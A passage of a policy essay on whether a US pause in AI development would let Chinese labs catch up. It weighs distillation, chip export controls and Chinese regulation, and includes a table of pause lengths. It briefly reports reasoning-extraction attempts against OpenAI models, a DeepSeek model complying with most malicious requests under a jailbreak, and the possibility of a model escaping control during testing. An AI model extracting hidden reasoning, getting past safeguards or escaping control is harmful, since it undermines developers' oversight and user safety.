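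Lambert disagrees, mainly because developers now train their best models with reinforcement learning. Most of the computing power in that process goes into generating the model's own attempts at problems, and another company's model cannot make those attempts for it. Distillation helps earlier, when a developer first teaches a model to reason or moves it into a new field. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that this earlier stage now contributes less to the finished model, and that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to help train Kimi K3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress.

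Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes a position between these views. It tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company approach the frontier with several times less computing power, which is probably not enough to offset the tenfold computing disadvantage that many Chinese companies face.

Measuring directly how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers from the companies' heavy investment that distillation must be worthwhile. The investment is good evidence that distillation is useful to them, but not that they would fall far behind without it.

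OpenAI has run a smaller version of this experiment, training copies of one model on either a stronger model's full reasoning or the summaries and answers that customers see. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI hides the full reasoning for this reason, and now bans thousands or tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

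In the autumn, after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released no major flagship model for more than two months. Some observers concluded that these developers had depended on distillation all along. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, called the later release of Kimi K3.1 Pro a direct counterexample, and cited Moonshot's statement that its previous model owed its gains to original changes in architecture.

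Neither inference is reliable, because Moonshot could have collected data before the defences improved, and more than half of attempts against OpenAI's September model still worked, according to the company's figures. Chinese models trained mostly after November will be a better test.

Even if distillation matters a great deal, a pause in American training would not end it, because the existing models would still be on sale. Suppose a Chinese lab is three months behind and a third of its speed comes from copying. If American labs stop for a year, it can keep copying for three months, until it draws level, and then continues at two thirds of its former speed. Over the year it makes 3 + 9 × ⅔ = 9 months of progress instead of 12, so the pass-through is one quarter. If copying supplied two thirds of its speed, the pass-through would be one half. A pause of only three months would have no pass-through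 in either case. (In Gan's model the follower has less to absorb as the gap narrows, so it begins to slow down earlier.)

A rule that delays a model's release but not further research may slow Chinese developers more than American ones, because the American company can use the new model internally while Chinese developers hoping to copy it have to wait. But Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback, worst for independent labs such as Moonshot and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

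### Ideas, open models and stolen secrets

American research also helps Chinese developers by showing them what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

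A US slowdown would delay discoveries that American labs have not yet made, so much of the delay to big breakthroughs should carry over to China. Chinese labs could still use everything already published, and they also do much of their own research. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu, now Z.ai, use far more computing power for experiments than for the final training of their models, which they would hardly need to do if they could simply copy.

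American open-weight models are probably a minor route for American progress to reach China. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, nearly twice as far behind as China's Kimi. American developers now also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, began fine-tuning its own model on text generated by an earlier Kimi model. Chinese developers also learn from each other's open models, so a technique that one acquires can quickly reach the rest. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits this open ecosystem with keeping China near the frontier despite its shortage of computing power.

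Theft is the hardest route to measure, because companies may never discover it or may choose not to disclose it. CNAS lists industrial espionage as one of China's three main ways around American restrictions, along with distillation and acquiring more computing power, but there is little public evidence of its effect on AI models. The effect could be very large, because anyone who stole a finished model's weights would have the model without training it. A slowdown would leave fewer new secrets to steal but would not protect existing ones. Better security would protect them, and a company might find it easier to introduce if it was moving more slowly.

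### Chips and export controls

China's greatest disadvantage is in chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

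The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the severity of the restrictions has varied. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department then began to consider licences for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. By November 2026, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) was describing the restrictions as tightening.

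Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites a criminal case in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. When Anthropic published the paper in May, American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

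An American slowdown would not by itself reduce China's supply of chips. Chinese companies would keep adding chips during a pause, and if American companies bought fewer, manufacturers would have more to sell to everyone else. Slowing the progress China makes by adding chips would take separate controls. Those controls would also limit distillation, because what a developer gains from another model's answers depends partly on how much computing power it has to train on them, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes. Lambert thinks restricting chips would achieve far more than trying to block distillation, which he considers almost impossible to stop completely.

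### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic argues in *2028* that if America and its allies close the loopholes in chip controls and stop unauthorised distillation, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, because more computing power allows more experiments and, increasingly, more AI systems working on AI research.

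The record so far gives this argument mixed support. SCSP, reading from a chart of Epoch AI's index of general ability, puts the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023, about three in January 2025 and about nine that November. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 five points ahead of Kimi K3. Export controls were in force throughout. Anthropic would attribute the narrowing to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, but Chinese engineering may explain much of it, and SCSP says the index cannot separate these explanations.

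A lead of 12 to 24 months would be unusually long, since the longest that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025 was 14 months. Anthropic offers the range as a possibility and does not calculate it from the figures on chips. Epoch AI supports part of the argument. It considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tighter controls therefore seem likely to lengthen the American lead, but it is much less certain that they would add a year.

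Anthropic has a commercial interest in the measures it recommends. Its Chinese rivals publish their models and charge much less. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that their models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. A 12-month American lead would also be a lead over these competitors. The paper also asks the government to promote exports of American AI, which Anthropic sells. The case for chip controls does not depend on trusting the company, because Lambert and Epoch AI reach similar conclusions about the importance of chips. Anthropic's claims about distillation need more caution, because they rest largely on account records that only it can see.

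### China's own AI rules

China could also choose to slow its own developers, and it already has some of the legal means. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to keep prohibited political content out of the services' answers. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content.

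These rules can delay a product launch but do not limit the speed of research. The 2023 measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore train a far more capable model, and use it to build the next one, without being subject to those measures.

The rules also seem to have done less to make developers test for catastrophic risks. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, according to Anthropic, and none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

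Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, thought it very unlikely that China would voluntarily follow American rules. The United States would also struggle to impose them on a company that develops a model in China and publishes the weights. China's registration system would give its government a convenient way to require dangerous-capability tests if it wanted them, for example under an agreement with the United States. For now, the system is better evidence that China can regulate AI companies than that it would slow them down.

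### What this means for different rules

If the US is delayed by *D* months and a fraction *f* of that delay passes through to China, the American lead shrinks by *D*(1 − *f*) months. A lead of *L* months therefore disappears after a US delay of *L*/(1 − *f*) months. The table applies this to three leads: the lag Raschka measured, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity, and the middle of the range Anthropic hopes for.

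| Lead at the start | No pass-through | One quarter | One half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months | 72 months |

It seems plausible that a US pause of about a year would delay Chinese developers by between a quarter and a half of its length. They clearly gain from American models and discoveries, but they also have capable researchers and a supply of chips that would keep growing. This range is a judgement, and for a short pause the fraction could be close to zero. If the range is right, a domestic pause of four to six months would use up a three-month lead, and one of nine to 14 months would use up a seven-month lead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research would probably use up either lead if America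 paused alone.

Disclosure rules cause far less delay. Stein-Perlman lists incident reports, reports on large training runs and clearer liability among the measures that need not slow American developers. A rule that requires what leading companies already do takes them almost no extra time, although, as he points out, it also adds little safety. It mainly affects less careful companies. Disclosure could help Chinese developers if the reports explained how to build a better model, so public versions should describe a model's dangers and safeguards without revealing training methods.

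Testing before release could even lengthen the American lead in unreleased models, if companies may continue their research while they wait. But allowing that research also weakens testing as a safety measure, because a dangerous model could still escape its developer's control or speed up the development of the next model during the test.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to build its successor is a harder case. If it delayed American progress by the full 90 days and slowed China by a quarter to a half as much, it would shorten the American lead by 45 to 68 days. Two such waits would shorten it by about three months or more. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. But the wait restricts AI-driven research, where America's greater computing power may soon help it most.

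Tighter chip controls could allow a longer slowdown by extending the US lead over China. With an 18-month lead and a pass-through of one half, meaning that a US pause would halve China's rate of progress, the US could pause for three years before China caught up. But the controls would have to work first. If the US government slowed its companies because it expected an 18-month lead, it might find that the lead was only three months.

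Stein-Perlman also asks whether the US should save its lead for later. A few extra months of safety work may be more useful when models are closer to being capable of causing a catastrophe, which is a reason not to use the whole lead on a pause now. But waiting is also risky, because a Chinese release as strong as Kimi K3 could shrink the lead before the US had used any of it.
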